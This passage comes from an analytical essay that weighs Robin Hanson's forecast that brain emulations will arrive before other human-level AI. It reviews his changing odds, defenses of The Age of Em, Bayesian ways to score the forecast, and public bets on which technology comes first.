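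The claim about transformers is harder to dismiss. The 2025 review says the field needs a network that predicts neurons' activity from their structure. But language models learned from an enormous supply of text, whereas such a network would have to learn from brains in which someone has both recorded the activity and mapped the wiring. Few such datasets exist. They include the fish and the cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, and the fish alone cost more than $10 million. Until laboratories produce many more, better networks will have little data to learn from.

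Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it has sped up tracing. Emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, and many of them handle physical tissue and can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. If half of a project's time went to laboratory work, instant software for everything else would only double its speed. AI could also design better experiments and microscopes, which might reduce the laboratory share but would not eliminate it.

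The 2026 memo estimates how quickly a human brain could be emulated if AI far beyond human ability arrived tomorrow and took over all the thinking. Neurons grown in a dish would still need one to three months to mature before anyone could learn from them how neurons change, and the chemical treatment of a brain would take several weeks. The team would have to succeed with a mouse before risking a human brain, and each attempt would take at least about two months. Scanning a human brain in three months instead of a year would require four times as many microscopes. The memo's total is about six months if nearly everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion, but it gives more than a year as the more realistic estimate.

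That would be very fast, and it could make the timing claim look good, but emulation would still come second. An AI that can run the research program for brain emulation, from the neuroscience to the design of the microscopes, can do nearly all the mental work humans do, or close to it. Human-level AI would therefore exist before the first emulation.

AI below human level could make emulation more likely to come first, but only if it speeds up emulation more than it speeds up AI research. A program like PATHFINDER does this, because it traces neurons and doesn't help develop language models. General-purpose systems that write code and analyze data help both fields. They probably help AI research more, since its experiments run on computers, while emulation researchers have to wait for brain tissue.

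For emulation to come first with AI's help, AI would have to become good enough to remove most of the obstacles to emulation, then stop improving for a decade or more while laboratories did the physical work. The memo's author thinks progress is unlikely to stall at that point. The slowdown in innovation that Hanson expects from falling population would not help emulation come first, because it would slow the laboratories too.

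## How proponents changed the claim

If neither more money nor help from AI is likely to put emulation first, its defenders can still make a weaker or different claim. Hanson has restated his odds several times since 2008. Koene now defends emulation research as a hedge, and a 2023 workshop discussed speeding it up to make AI safer. Readers can also reinterpret *The Age of Em* so that the success of language models no longer counts against it.

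### Hanson's odds from 2007 to 2026

A year before his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson (2007) posted *What best evidence for fast AI?* to a mailing list. He started from a rough estimate of how long emulation would take and compared other AI with that. His odds on which would come first therefore depended on both dates, and news about either should have changed them.

When Hanson first leaned toward emulation, one of the rival approaches he took seriously was Cyc, a project whose staff enter facts about the world by hand as logical statements so that a program can reason from them. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he thought well of Cyc in 2008. By 2011 he had conceded that it might know too little or store its knowledge in the wrong format. Machine learning has since overtaken Cyc's approach almost everywhere.

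The table lists his main statements in order. The fourth comes from a talk to emulation researchers, which Foresight Institute's *What if Cheap Emulations?* (2023) summarizes.

| Date and place | Which comes first | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, blog debate | "I guess emulation will come first" | Emulation in two to six decades |
| 2016, summary of *The Age of Em* | Emulation "likely" to bring the next economic era | Within perhaps a century |
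| About 2022, Return | Emulation "a bit more likely" than language-model AI | Even odds of human-level AI of any kind by about 2150 |
| 2023, Foresight workshop | No odds given | The age of em could begin in the next century |
| 2026, Info-Tech interview | "Not obviously" emulation, but "a substantial chance" | Later than he had hoped |

The table omits the 80 percent he once gave because that was his estimated chance that the book would be a useful guide to the future, not that ems would come first.

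Hanson's wording hardly changed between 2008 and about 2022, but the comparison did. In 2008 Hanson named only two feasible approaches, so favoring one meant giving it more than half the probability. In Return, Hanson compared emulation only with AI based on language models, which leaves open the possibility that another kind of AI comes first. Someone who gave emulation 35 percent, language models 30 percent and everything else 35 percent could truthfully call emulation "a bit more likely" than language models while thinking it would probably not come first.

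He has reason to give that third kind substantial weight. He told Info-Tech that each earlier burst of excitement came with a whole new technology that could do things machines could not do before. He also said that another AI boom might come in 30 years and might lead to full replacement of human workers. If that boom follows the pattern, it would also come with a new technology.

By 2026 he had dropped the comparison. His phrase "a substantial chance" could mean 20 percent or 45 percent. He also said it was "not crazy" to think that an em would be the first human-level AI, which most people wouldn't say about something they considered more likely than not. But he had always hedged. Around the time of the book, he was already saying that emulation was not obviously going to happen, so the later hedging is no sign that he changed his mind.

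A rough calculation indicates how far his odds should have moved. Suppose that in 2008 he gave emulation a 55 percent chance of coming first, and that the situation in 2026, with language models far along and nobody yet able to emulate a mouse, was twice as likely to arise if other AI was going to come first as it was if emulation was. His estimate should then fall to 38 percent, or to 29 percent if the situation was three times as likely. Either figure is "a substantial chance". The answer in Return implies a much smaller update, though he gave it when GPT-3 was still the best-known language model and there was less evidence to update on.

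The claim that brain emulation would come first has weakened, but probably not by much, and Hanson has never presented the change as a concession. His dates have changed more. In a 2023 post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected the world economy to shift to much faster growth "sometime in the next few centuries", if past trends continue. By 2026 he feared that those trends would not continue.

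### Why he expects a delay

Hanson doesn't blame language models for the delay. The reason he gave Info-Tech is that humanity has damaged the process by which cultures adapt.

He thinks of cultures as a cloud of points that has to follow a moving target, the set of habits that work in current conditions. Whether the cloud keeps up depends on how many cultures there are, how severe the consequences of failure are, how fast the target moves, and how much cultures drift for unrelated reasons. Three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each. Famine, disease and war destroyed the ones that adapted badly. The world economy doubled about once every thousand years, so conditions changed slowly, and the cultures resisted change.

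Hanson argues that all four conditions have since got worse. The world's elites now share nearly one culture, and wealth and peace protect it from the consequences of its mistakes. The economy doubles every 20 years, 50 times as fast as before, and people now admire those who set out to change their culture. His clearest example of the result is the fall in birth rates during a time of peace and plenty. He expects population to shrink, innovation to slow with it, and insular groups with many children to replace the present civilization. He named the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews), who he says have doubled every 20 years for a century. If the two groups number about 2.5 million people now, they would reach a billion in roughly 175 years at that rate.

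This argument depends on his view that language models are far from human level. He told his interviewer that advanced AI would plausibly solve the fertility problem if people let it multiply, though it might inherit the deeper cultural problem. So if human-level AI arrives in the next few decades, the decline he fears may never slow innovation, and that AI will have come before ems.

Even then, a poorer society would have copies of working language models and published instructions for training more, but no emulation of any mammal. Hanson's best reply would be that the knowledge might not survive. He fears that the groups who inherit the world will discard much of what people have learned, a loss he compared to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. If they lost both AI and neuroscience, the two routes would start again from nearly the same place a few centuries from now, and near-even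 odds would be reasonable again. But this defense requires a collapse deep enough to erase one of the most widely copied technologies in the world, followed by a full recovery.

Hanson still gives talks about *The Age of Em*, but he told Info-Tech that most of his energy now goes to cultural drift. Foresight Institute's page *Robin Hanson* has recordings of his talks on both topics from the same 2026 meeting in Puerto Rico.

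### Koene's hedge

In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) defends emulation research without claiming that emulation will come first. Koene builds on an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thought general AI would most likely arrive later this decade.

Aschenbrenner measured progress in effective compute, which counts both the calculations that go into an AI model and the efficiency of the algorithms that use them. He expected effective compute to grow by more than ten factors of ten during the 2020s. Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, produced 1 to 1.5 factors of ten per decade at its best. But he thought most of the current speed came from gains that developers can make only once. Spending on a single model had grown from a million dollars and was heading toward computing clusters that would cost $100 billion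 or even $1 trillion. Chip designers had moved from general-purpose processors to specialized ones that use less precise numbers. Once AI companies have hired most of the talented people, they cannot keep multiplying their research staff. He wrote that if these gains did not produce general AI by the early 2030s, progress would be several times slower afterward.

Koene thought this "or bust" half of the argument deserved as much attention as the other half. His case has six steps:

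1. Effective compute cannot keep growing this fast beyond about 2030.
2. If AI is not general by the time a cluster costs $100 billion to $1 trillion, more scale will probably not pay, compared for instance with hiring human researchers.
3. Progress will then depend on new ideas about systems and algorithms.
4. Those ideas may well have to come from the human brain.
5. To get them, researchers must study how the brain's regions work together, in the detail that emulation requires.
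6. Everyone will know within a few years whether scaling has worked, so anyone who wants a hedge for the next decade should start on emulation now.

The first step looks sound. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than they spent the year before. At that growth rate, their spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of what the whole US economy now produces in a year. Nobody expects that, so growth in spending has to slow within a few years.

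The second step is weaker. At $250,000 a year for each researcher, $1 trillion would pay for four million researcher-years. But a company that built a general AI could run many copies of it for years and sell their work to everyone, so research alone would not have to cover the cluster's cost. The comparison favors human researchers only if the AI fails to become general or costs too much to run.

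The weakest step in the argument is from needing new ideas to getting them from the brain. Aschenbrenner called algorithmic progress the hardest part to predict, and he did not expect it to hit a firm limit. AI companies will keep looking for new methods, and so far they have found most of them without studying brains. Koene says only that the insights "may very well" have to come from the brain, but that possibility is enough if brain emulation is meant only as a hedge.

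He prefers emulation to neuroscience in general for more specific reasons. He thinks that people who borrow from the brain tend to copy one part at a time, such as the layers of the visual cortex. One region's algorithm might achieve little alone, however much computing power it gets, but a great deal when combined with others. The region around the hippocampus, for example, can store an event after a single exposure. He also distrusts methods that look for correlations between brain activity and behavior, citing a 2017 paper in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simple microprocessor and learned little about how it processed information. With a circuit-level model of a particular brain, researchers could trace a thought that depends on something the person had learned and check each step.

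If that worked, though, the researchers would know the algorithm, and AI developers could use it without emulating anybody. The hedge would then produce brain-inspired AI, which Bostrom and Byrnes expected to overtake emulation, so a successful hedge could make the emulation-first forecast false.

Scaling has continued for two more years without Koene's "bust." Spending has kept rising, and so have the time horizons that METR measures. Aschenbrenner's window of five to ten years will not end until sometime between 2029 and 2034. The chance that scaling will fail completely looks smaller than it did in 2024, and so does the expected payoff of the hedge. But the hedge is cheap enough to be worth buying even if failure is unlikely. Schons estimates that emulating a fly or a larval fish would cost about $100 million, or 1/7,000 of what those four companies plan to spend this year.

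Aschenbrenner's numbers can also be used to estimate when emulation could still come first. If human-level AI needs two more factors of ten in effective compute after 2030, and effective compute then grows at the old pace of Moore's law, AI would reach human level between 2043 and 2050. Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation, the late 2040s, falls in the same period. If AI needs five more factors of ten, it would reach human level between 2063 and 2080, and Sandberg's median date for emulation, 2064, is near the start of that range. A long enough shortfall would therefore make the race close again, provided that somebody funds emulation in the meantime and nobody finds a better algorithm.

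### Emulation as something to hurry

Sandberg chaired the 2023 Foresight workshop, where Hanson gave the talk summarized above. The organizers noted that many people had come to expect general AI sooner, and asked whether researchers could speed up emulation enough to change which came first. They reasoned that an em would start out with human values because it would be a copy of a person, and that having such minds around might make other AI less dangerous.

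Years earlier, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at Yudkowsky's institute had generally thought it would probably be safer for emulation to come first, though they expected that further analysis might change their minds. Eth took the same position in 2017. By 2023 the idea had become more urgent because of progress in other AI.

The case for speeding up emulation assumes that the forecast is wrong. If emulation were going to arrive first, a workshop on how to reverse the order would be unnecessary. Sandberg's 2014 model estimated dates only for emulation, so it doesn't give the odds of emulation coming first. Chairing such a workshop is consistent with believing that other AI is ahead, but a chair may not share the premise of every session.

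How much emulation research would have to speed up depends on when other human-level AI arrives. Sandberg's median forecast for emulation is 2064, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 for general AI if it comes this century. To finish by 2050, emulation research would have to do 38 years' work in 24, or go 1.6 times as fast. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, emulation research would have to go more than four times as fast, which the physical work on brain tissue makes much harder. Hurrying could also fail, as critics of emulation research fear, if it gives AI developers useful ideas from the brain before anyone finishes an emulation.

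The safety argument can hold even if emulation comes second. An emulation that arrives a few years after other human-level AI might still help people supervise it, if the emulation is affordable and can learn. But anyone who argues this way has given up the claim that emulation would come first and is instead making a recommendation about research funding. The date when human-level AI arrives can't refute that recommendation.

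Hanson's talk at the workshop seems to have been on a different subject. According to Foresight's summary, he discussed what would follow from affordable emulations and recommended preparing for job losses. The summary doesn't mention getting emulations sooner.

### *The Age of Em* as a conditional study

The title of that talk, *What if Cheap Emulations?*, reflects the conditional reading, in which the book describes what would follow from cheap ems and is justified even if the chance of getting them is only 1 percent.

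Hanson repeated the 1 percent argument to Info-Tech and gave another purpose for the book. People often told him that nobody can say much about the future because it could go in too many directions, so he included more detail than most readers wanted to prove them wrong. He chose ems because people already know a great deal about how humans behave, whereas AI in general could take a vast number of forms, and language models still could. That is a good reason to study ems first, but it doesn't support the forecast that they will arrive first.

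Hanson has treated other scenarios the same way. In a proposal to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he listed emulation as one of three sources of human-level AI, alongside a steady accumulation of software tools and a breakthrough in the design of minds. He offered to spend three years analyzing a world with many competing AIs that came from steady progress in software, and chose to predict what was likely to happen rather than recommend what people should do. So he probably did not think emulation was the only scenario worth attention.

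Hanson was already separating the consequences of emulation from its probability in 2008, so his defenders did not invent the conditional reading as an excuse after language models succeeded. That reading is also hard to defeat. The book's scenario requires ems to come first by a wide enough margin to have an age of their own. If they have a 30 percent chance of coming first, and a third of those cases give them a long enough lead, the scenario has a 10 percent chance. Their chance of coming first would have to fall to about 3 percent before the scenario's chance fell to 1 percent.

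The weakness of this defense is that it supports only the book's method, not the stronger claims in the book's summary about which technology would come first. A reader can set those claims aside and still learn from the book's economic analysis. But that means giving up the emulation-first forecast, so the quality of the analysis cannot then count as evidence for it.

### Its economics applied to language models

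Another way to defend the book is to keep its economics but replace ems with language models. Hanson's ems matter economically because an owner can pay once to train a worker and then make any number of copies, which is also true of a language model. The book also describes "spurs", copies that an em makes for a task of a few hours and then ends or retires. A company does much the same when it starts a thousand copies of a language model, gives each a task and shuts them all down. The Cognitive Revolution's 2024 episode with Hanson included a segment comparing ems with language models.

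Some of Hanson's predictions about brain emulations ("ems") carry over well to language models. He expects competition to push the price of language models down to the cost of running them, much as it would push down wages in an em economy. His views on the structure of the AI industry have also held up, even though no ems exist. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges him more accurate than Yudkowsky in predicting that AI designs would converge on a common standard, that improvements would pass easily from one project to another, and that computing power would matter more than clever algorithms.

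But the book's detail depends on the worker being human. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2016), complained that Hanson's analysis tacitly assumes that ems are as human as the reader. If Hanson were neutral about this, Caplan argued, about half the book would be about the lives of biological humans, and he put the actual share at about 2 percent. Caplan's point concerned the philosophy of mind, but it also applies to language models. The book's chapters on em friendship, sleep, politics and retirement follow from what people are like, and a language model needs none of these things. If the copyable workers are not people, the economics should mostly describe the lives of biological humans, who get only Caplan's 2 percent of the book. Hanson's advice to them, which he repeated in 2026, is to own a wide spread of assets and set up insurance now against losing jobs to robots.

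Language models also break his simplifying assumption that nobody can splice one worker's skill into another's mind. Developers do something like that with neural networks. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that when two image-generating networks start from the same training and then specialize differently, averaging their weights can give a sensible mixture of the two. That makes the workers of a language-model economy much easier to redesign than ems, and their long-run behavior much harder to predict from what people know about humans.

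The book's most dramatic prediction, an economy that doubles every few months or faster, applies least to other kinds of AI, because it requires factories to produce every worker they need. If AI did 90 percent of the work and people had to do the rest, in fixed proportions, then moving everyone into the remaining tenth would multiply output by ten at most. That is just over three doublings, or about 66 years of growth at the usual pace. Further growth would again depend on more people, or on AI that could do part of the remaining tenth. An economy of ems could keep doubling because an em can do whatever its original could.

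Applying the book to language models preserves its account of cheap copies and competition but drops most of its sociology. It also makes explosive growth conditional on AI doing every kind of work. The forecast that emulation would come first is also lost, since this reading makes sense only if another kind of AI arrived before ems.

### Language models as loose emulations

A bolder defense is that the forecast came true because language models are a kind of emulation. Developers train them to predict what people wrote, so the models learn to respond to many inputs roughly as a person would. On this view, engineers copied the brain's software from its output instead of its wiring.

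Hanson's own argument fits this reading surprisingly well. When he bet that emulations would be the first AI to dominate, he reasoned that rebuilding a complex, well-adapted system from scratch costs a huge amount, and that people usually do better to adapt the old one, as with languages and legal codes. He thought the human mind was such a system and that the economy had adapted to it in great detail, so a new kind of mind that could reuse most of that detail would have a strong advantage. Language models did reuse languages, legal codes and a great deal else that people had written down. The principle turned out to be right, but much of what the models reused came from text, which was far easier to collect than brains.

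However, a language model is not an em by Hanson's own definitions. The book defines an em by the patterns of signals in a particular human brain, and a language model does not copy any brain's signals. His bet contrasts the cell connections of one brain with the general algorithms found in AI journals, and language models are close to the algorithms. In Return, he also listed language-model AI and brain emulations as separate kinds, and called emulations "far more human-like".

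A looser definition would still be hard to meet with text if it required emulating a particular person. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day, a typical figure, produces about 290 million words in 50 years. Developers train large models on trillions of words, at least 10,000 times as many. A model trained to talk like Steve would therefore have to learn most of what it knows from other people and only a little from him. It might answer his emails convincingly, but testing whether it thinks as he does would require questions he never answered in the recordings.

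If the definition does not require copying a particular person, almost any AI that learns from human behavior counts as an emulation, including a program that learned chess from human games. The forecast would then be nearly impossible to get wrong, and it would no longer be tied to the scanning and cell-modeling technologies that Hanson used to estimate its timing. The looser definition preserves the insight that copying is easier than inventing, but it does not guarantee that the copy can do whatever the original could.

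Hanson has also connected people with AI of any kind without calling it emulation. He told Info-Tech that AIs are literally our descendants in Darwin's sense, because they will share features with us that we caused them to have, and that humans have long passed on most of what matters through culture. He said he did not much mind if the future failed to share all his values, as long as its inhabitants found their lives about as meaningful as people do now. In Return, he had argued in favor of ems that their world would hold much more of what people value. If any AI can be a worthy descendant, it matters less to him which kind arrives first.

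## How to score the forecast before human-level AI exists

Nobody can judge the forecast right or wrong until someone builds the first human-level AI, whether by brain emulation or another method. Until then, news about language models or emulation can only raise or lower the odds that it is right. Even optimists do not expect a human emulation before the late 2040s, so the forecast has almost no chance of coming true before then, but it would prove false if a company built human-level software sooner. If neither technology ever arrives, the forecast will never be settled.

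A scorer also has to decide what counts as AI. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, wrote that Hanson was forecasting "transformative AI of a sort" this century. In March 2022, Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster who has bet against Hanson, replied that Hanson's recent statements put AI more than a century away. In his blog post *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Karnofsky traced the confusion to whether ems count as transformative AI. If they do, Hanson can forecast transformative AI this century, in the form of ems, and still think that other AI is much further off.

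### Which believer would have been more surprised

The 2023 reviewer of the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate tried to score the forecast before its outcome was known. To avoid picking only the good or bad predictions, the reviewer used a single document, the collected debate of about 700 pages, and considered only predictions on which the following 15 years had brought strong evidence. For each one, the reviewer asked whether someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened. Someone who trusted Yudkowsky in 2008 would have been less surprised by 2023, so the reviewer concluded that his position on ems was far more accurate, though this justified only a small update.

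Those two judgments are consistent because the odds on the technologies are separate from the credit due to Hanson and Yudkowsky. Suppose the two disagreed modestly, with Hanson giving other AI a 45 percent chance of coming first and Yudkowsky giving it 65 percent. If human-level software appeared tomorrow, it would settle the question, and Yudkowsky would have given the true outcome 1.4 times as much probability as Hanson did. He could earn no more credit than that from this one question. The odds that emulation will come first have no such limit, and events since 2008 can move them a long way.

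The obvious defense is that the forecast could still come true. The reviewer had already considered this defense when scoring Hanson's hopes for the hand-built Cyc database. Cyc still has customers, and someone could say that its approach might yet succeed. The reviewer accepted that this was logically coherent but still scored the prediction against Hanson. The defense is stronger for brain emulations, because Hanson's dates for them run to 2068.

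Readers of the review disagreed. One thought it reasonable to postpone judgment on most questions, since Hanson believes the end is still far off, but thought a few were already clear. This reader considered Yudkowsky clearly ahead on short timelines and very general AI designs, and Hanson clearly ahead on the importance of computing power and huge investment. Another wrote that Yudkowsky's mistakes looked fixable and that Hanson's position was hard to defend at all. Yudkowsky has also claimed that events had matched his views better than Hanson's.

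A reader who went back to Hanson's old predictions made a more specific complaint. Hanson had expected that AI able to use Cyc's database would be feasible well before AI able to use ordinary human writing, and language models have refuted that. He had also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could create human-level intelligence. That claim is still open because no such system has reached human level, but it looks much less likely to be right than it once did. The same reader warned that judging afterward whose worldview fit events better is not the same as having a forecasting record.

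At the other extreme, one commenter called language models toys and scored the race a draw. The commenter claimed that everyone in the field knew by 2005 that statistical methods would produce impressive products for a decade or two while real progress toward general AI stayed slow. Since the following years had gone exactly as expected, the commenter argued, they were no evidence about which technology would come first.

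### Turning surprise into odds

Bayes' rule turns the reviewer's test into a calculation. The updated odds that emulation comes first equal the original odds divided by how many times more likely the events since 2008 were if other AI comes first than if emulation does. Someone who started at 55 percent had odds of 55 to 45, or 1.22 to 1. If the events were five times more likely in a future where other AI comes first, the odds fall to 0.24 to 1, a probability of about 20 percent.

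| How many times likelier the events were if other AI comes first | Emulation first, starting from 55% | Emulation first, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 55% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 45% | 22% |
| 5 | 20% | 8% |
| 20 | 6% | 2% |

The commenter who saw a draw is in the top row. Someone in the bottom row would think the race is nearly over from either starting point. So arguments about what Hanson believed in 2008 are mostly about the smaller of the two unknowns.

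The likelihood ratio depends mostly on the language models and only slightly on the fact that nobody has emulated a mouse. Someone who expected the first human emulation in 2060 would not have expected a mouse by 2026, so the lack of one is nearly as likely if emulation comes first as if other AI does. If the chance of no mouse by now was 98 percent in futures where other AI comes first and 85 percent in futures where emulation does, this evidence favors other AI by a ratio of about 1.15.

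One way to score the forecast now is to estimate how likely AI as good as today's was to appear by 2026, first assuming that emulation will come before other human-level AI and then assuming the reverse. A critic might put these chances at 8 and 40 percent, so that today's AI counts against the forecast by a ratio of 5. Someone who agrees with Hanson that bursts of exciting AI come around every generation and then fade might say 30 and 45 percent, a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 20 requires believing that systems this capable almost never stall for decades, and so lowering the critic's 8 percent to around 2.

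These numbers can only be estimated. The low ratio has become harder to defend because the earlier bursts produced nothing that earned over $100 billion a year or finished tasks that take a skilled person two days. The high ratio also seems to reflect too much confidence, because spending on AI cannot keep growing at its present rate and nobody has seen what happens to progress when that growth slows. A ratio around 3 to 8 looks easier to defend than either.

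Multiplying the likelihood ratios for longer time horizons, higher revenue and better benchmark scores would overstate the evidence, because all three come from the same improvement in the same models. If each favored other AI two to one, multiplying would give eight to one, but the combined ratio should be closer to two to one.

The ratio should rise a good deal if AI's income spreads well beyond programming, which is Hanson's own payment test, or if models start learning on the job, which would remove one of the clearest advantages an em would have. It should fall toward 1.5 if progress stalls for ten years once spending levels off. A working emulation of a fish or a fly would also support the forecast, but less than the forecast's supporters might hope, because most of the physical work on a human brain would still remain.

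### The bets on which comes first

Hanson likes bets because they force people to say what they mean, and he has made at least two on whether emulation will come before other human-level AI. The better documented one is with Joshua Fox, who writes about AI risk. Under the terms Hanson posted, the bet is settled when general AI of at least human level controls more computing power than biological humans do, counting human brains as computers. If emulations control most of the AI's share of that power, Fox pays Hanson the value at that time of $3,000 invested in funds like the S&P 500 on the day of the bet. Otherwise Hanson pays Fox the same amount. At 7 percent a year, the $3,000 would grow to about $88,000 in fifty years.

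Hanson offered even odds, so he presumably thought his side at least as likely to win as not. He asked who else would take a side and at what odds. In the comments on another of his offers, around 2016, someone proposed betting $1,000 against his $10 that other AI would come first.

The bet is void if its terms make little sense when the time comes, for example if nobody can tell whether an AI is general or whether it derives from an emulation. That could easily happen. A neural network trained to imitate a partial brain model would be hard to assign to either side. Hanson told a commenter that anything that started from a working simulation of a particular human brain is still an em, however much people modify it afterward. This settles some unclear cases, but not that of the neural network.

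Scoring the bet by computing power also favors ems, because one em would use as many chips as a thousand or more copies of a leading language model. If that ratio lasted, Hanson could win the bet even if ems did less than a thousandth of the work.

Barnett's bet with Hanson uses a different measure. It reportedly takes effect once fewer than 10 percent of American adults are working or looking for work. Hanson wins if em-like AI then contributes more to GDP than other AI, and Barnett wins if it contributes less. Barnett put the question to Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, as *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In October 2024 its 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3 percent chance. Moving from 55 percent to 3 percent would take evidence favoring other AI by about 40 to 1, so most of the forecasters surely started much lower than 55 percent. Seventy-one is also a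 small number of forecasters, and nobody has much incentive to think hard about a question that may not resolve in their lifetimes.

US labor force participation has been around 62 percent, far above the 10 percent trigger. One percentage point is about 2.76 million people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, so roughly 140 million people would have to leave the labor force. In June 2026, 48 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the US labor force participation rate fall below 10%?* estimated March 2072, with a range from August 2043 to 2197. Hanson would be over 110 by then. He once told a commenter that he was willing to commit his descendants to a bet of this kind.

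*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of five groups, including academic economists, AI company employees and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected labor force participation to fall only slightly by 2030, in line with demographic change. Economists gave a 14 percent chance to very rapid AI progress, and expected a large fall in participation if that happened.

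Because the trigger could come long after human-level AI, the bet measures which kind of AI dominates, and that may not be the kind that came first. If software reached human level in 2050 and ems in 2064, but ems were doing most of the work by 2072, Hanson would win the bet although his forecast had failed. He could also lose although his forecast was right, if the first em arrived in 2048 but cost too much to hire and cheaper software took over a few years later. And the bet could stay open for decades after everyone knew which technology had come first, if people kept working after AI could replace them because customers preferred human nurses or the law protected jobs.

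Hanson also bet that the GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, and he lost. The Metaculus question *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020) opened in August 2020 and resolved No. The result is not direct evidence about emulation, but the bet tested his expectation that AI would earn little for a long time, which proved wrong within five years.

A deadline makes a forecast easier to score, as an August 2026 bet on economic growth shows. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that real GDP per capita will grow at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho took the other side. According to *growth bet* (2026), the first group staked $60,000 against $240,000, which implies a 20 percent chance of such growth.

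Neither side of the bet mentioned brain emulation, but the result will be evidence about it. Suppose emulation has a 20 percent chance of coming first, and growth this fast has a 24 percent chance if other AI will come first and a 4 percent chance if emulation will. The overall chance of such growth is then 20 percent, which matches the stakes. If the growth happens, emulation's chance of coming first falls to 4 percent. If it doesn't, the chance rises to 24 percent. One year of such growth would therefore count against Hanson's forecast much more than a few years without it would count in its favor.

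### Which defenses came before the evidence

One reader of the 2023 review compared some predictions to astrology, where the skill is to write things that people will later read as correct. The reader thought a prediction may have been astrology all along if people still argue about how it turned out after its date has passed. The order claim's date hasn't passed, so it is too early to make that charge, but its defenses can be checked in a similar way. A defense deserves more trust if its proponents offered it before language models succeeded, if some observation would count against it, and if it predicts something its opponents don't already expect.

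| Defense | When proponents first offered it | What would count against it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models are far from human level | Before; Hanson argued this about AI in general by 2019 | AI taking a high share of what employers now pay people | AI revenue levels off near 1.2 times today's software revenue, half of it from software |
| Software rots, so brains keep their lead | Before | Code written by AI that stays easy to change for years | Such code decays faster than code written by people |
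| Emulation lacked money | Partly before; Sandberg's 2014 model let large-scale research start as late as 2044 | A well-funded fly or fish project that fails | About $100 million buys a tested emulation within three to eight years |
| An em can do whatever its original could | Before, in 2016 | Nothing, since it follows from what "faithful" means | Nothing about dates |
| *The Age of Em* is a conditional study | Before, in 2008 | The scenario's chance falling below about 1 percent | Nothing about order |
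| Language models are loose emulations | After | Nothing | Nothing |

The claim that language models are far from human level does best, but it is also the only one on which Hanson has already lost a bet. The claim still has value because the revenue figure he gave in 2026 is much larger and leaves room for several more years of growth. But he has now raised the figure once, and raising it again would be hard to excuse if AI companies pass the new one on income from clinics, law firms and call centers.

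Sandberg's late starting dates protect only the timing claim, because every decade without funding for emulation also gives other AI more time.

A reading of the forecast isn't a good defense just because it is old. The conditional reading is as old as the forecast but does not support it. The loose-emulation reading would support the forecast, but anyone who now counts language models as ems would have to reject the test Hanson accepted when he bet money against Fox.

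The bigger risk is that defenders switch between these replies. While AI income stays concentrated in programming, they can say that language models are far from human level. If the income spreads, they can say that emulation lacked funding. If software then does nearly every job, they can say that the software was a kind of emulation or that the book's forecast was only conditional. Each reply may be reasonable at the time, but together they leave no outcome in which the forecast was wrong. A defender could avoid this by choosing one reply now and attaching a date, for example by betting that AI revenue will still be under $1.2 trillion at the end of 2033 and that somebody will have a tested fly or fish emulation by then.
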